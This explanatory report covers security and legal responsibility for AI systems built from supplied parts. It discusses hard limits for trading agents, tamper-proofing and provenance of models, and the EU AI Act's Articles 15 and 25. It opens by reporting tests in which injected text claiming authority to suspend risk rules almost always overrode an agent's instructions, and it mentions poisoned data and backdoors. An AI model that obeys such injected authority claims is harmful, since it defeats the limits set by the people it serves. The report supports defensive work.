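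These limits have to be in a program that the agent cannot change, or at the broker or bank. Other text can override a limit written into a model's instructions. In tests by Na and colleagues, text that claimed the authority to suspend the risk rules almost always worked.

Fixed limits are most useful where the harm depends on a quantity, such as an amount of money or a speed. They offer less protection to someone who is wrongly refused a loan. A lender can set an alarm for a sudden change in its refusal rate, but one extra refusal will not trigger it, so applicants also need a way to have the decision reviewed.

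### How many organizations use these measures?

The available figures suggest that many systems lack basic protection, but these figures cover only a few areas. In Liu and Tsai's sample, 19 of 198 repositories stated which version of the conversion program the publisher had used, and 18 of those came from two publishers. Liu and Tsai did not count how many publishers sign their models.

Developers of ordinary software have done much better at making their files checkable. Liu and Tsai report that, after about a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in a version of Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible in continuous tests. This means someone can build such a package twice in different environments and get identical files.

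RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates tampering with a model as moderately difficult and its consequences as high. It reports that tampering has become easier because open model repositories have grown and provenance controls are weak. For example, users can't verify a model's history. This is an expert assessment and does not measure how many organizations lack those controls.

Wang and Saxena's review of trading agents found gaps besides the missing limits. Of the seven designs with public code, two ran model-written code directly on the host computer, without a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the code can reach). Four lacked a component that their papers or documentation described, so a buyer should inspect the controls in the software itself. Commercial systems may be better protected than these research prototypes.

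The survey of US banks mentioned earlier covers operating companies. However, its 72% figure is the share of banks that lacked at least one of two things, a shutdown mechanism or a procedure for reporting failures, so the share without a shutdown mechanism could be much lower. The survey also comes from Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks.

### Who is responsible when suppliers differ?

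NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the access they need and the stage at which they act. It notes that different organizations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, and that each application can add its own weaknesses.

The taxonomy can help companies agree on terms and list threats, but it does not assign legal responsibility. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) point out in *FRAME* that the taxonomy also leaves owners to decide which risks to deal with first.

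The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. A company that builds a hiring system on a supplier's model therefore cannot leave protection against backdoors entirely to the supplier.

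Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify what level of protection is appropriate. It suggests redundancy as one way to make systems robust, but duplicate sensors or models can all fail under the same attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Companies can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, to the extent that their declaration of conformity under that law covers those requirements.

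The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text of the AI Act's supply-chain rules. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. For example, a bank that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then give the bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

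The provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components that specify the information, access and help the provider needs to comply with the law. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A free, open-source package can therefore be used in a high-risk system without an agreement, even if an attack on it could change every decision.

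As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that delays in standards and national supervision made compliance more burdensome than expected.

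### One responsible company or many?

The argument for making the company that assembles the system responsible is that it sees the whole system and knows what the decisions are for. The maker of a language model cannot foresee every bank's approval rule, and the supplier of an income feed does not know how much an error changes an applicant's score. The assembling company can test the system end to end, add independent checks and limit the final action. It is also easier for a refused applicant to complain to one company than to find out which of ten suppliers made the mistake.

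But that company may be unable to inspect the parts it buys. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that it may not know all its indirect suppliers, and that some of them may not know their product is part of a high-risk system. An agent can also connect to an outside service for the first time while running. Requiring one company to make agreements with all these suppliers could be an excessive burden.

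Suppliers can also fix some problems with less effort than their customers. Only LiteLLM's developers could cancel the key that let attackers into their release system, and one cancellation would have protected all their users. A model's maker knows more about its training data and earlier failures than a bank can learn by testing the model. If the supplier has no duty to share such information, each customer has to search for the same weakness separately.

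Schnurr proposes passing information along the supply chain. The provider of the high-risk system would have agreements with its direct suppliers, who would collect what they need from their own suppliers. They could share test results, known vulnerabilities and security updates, and report sensitive details to a regulator or trusted third party instead of publishing them. This would follow existing contracts and require far fewer agreements.

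The arrangement could also leave gaps. Schnurr would apply Article 25's rule on written agreements only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so earlier suppliers would have to help only if their own contracts required it. He would also generally let suppliers exclude high-risk uses, to keep the rules from spreading to ordinary digital services. These limits would benefit large suppliers, and companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes his paper. Schnurr takes full responsibility for the paper's conclusions.

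There are also practical reasons to limit suppliers' duties. Broad requests for information from thousands of customers could slow a supplier's response to urgent ones. Sharing details of an unfixed vulnerability too widely could also help attackers.

It is probably best to make one company answerable for the final decision and require each supplier to disclose and fix problems that only that supplier can see or control. The AI Act partly follows this approach, but agreements with suppliers have to be specific to be useful. For example, a bank could require its model supplier to report a stolen signing key within a day and to keep records of changes to the model. The bank would still need its own limit on payments, because even a prompt warning could arrive after the money had gone.
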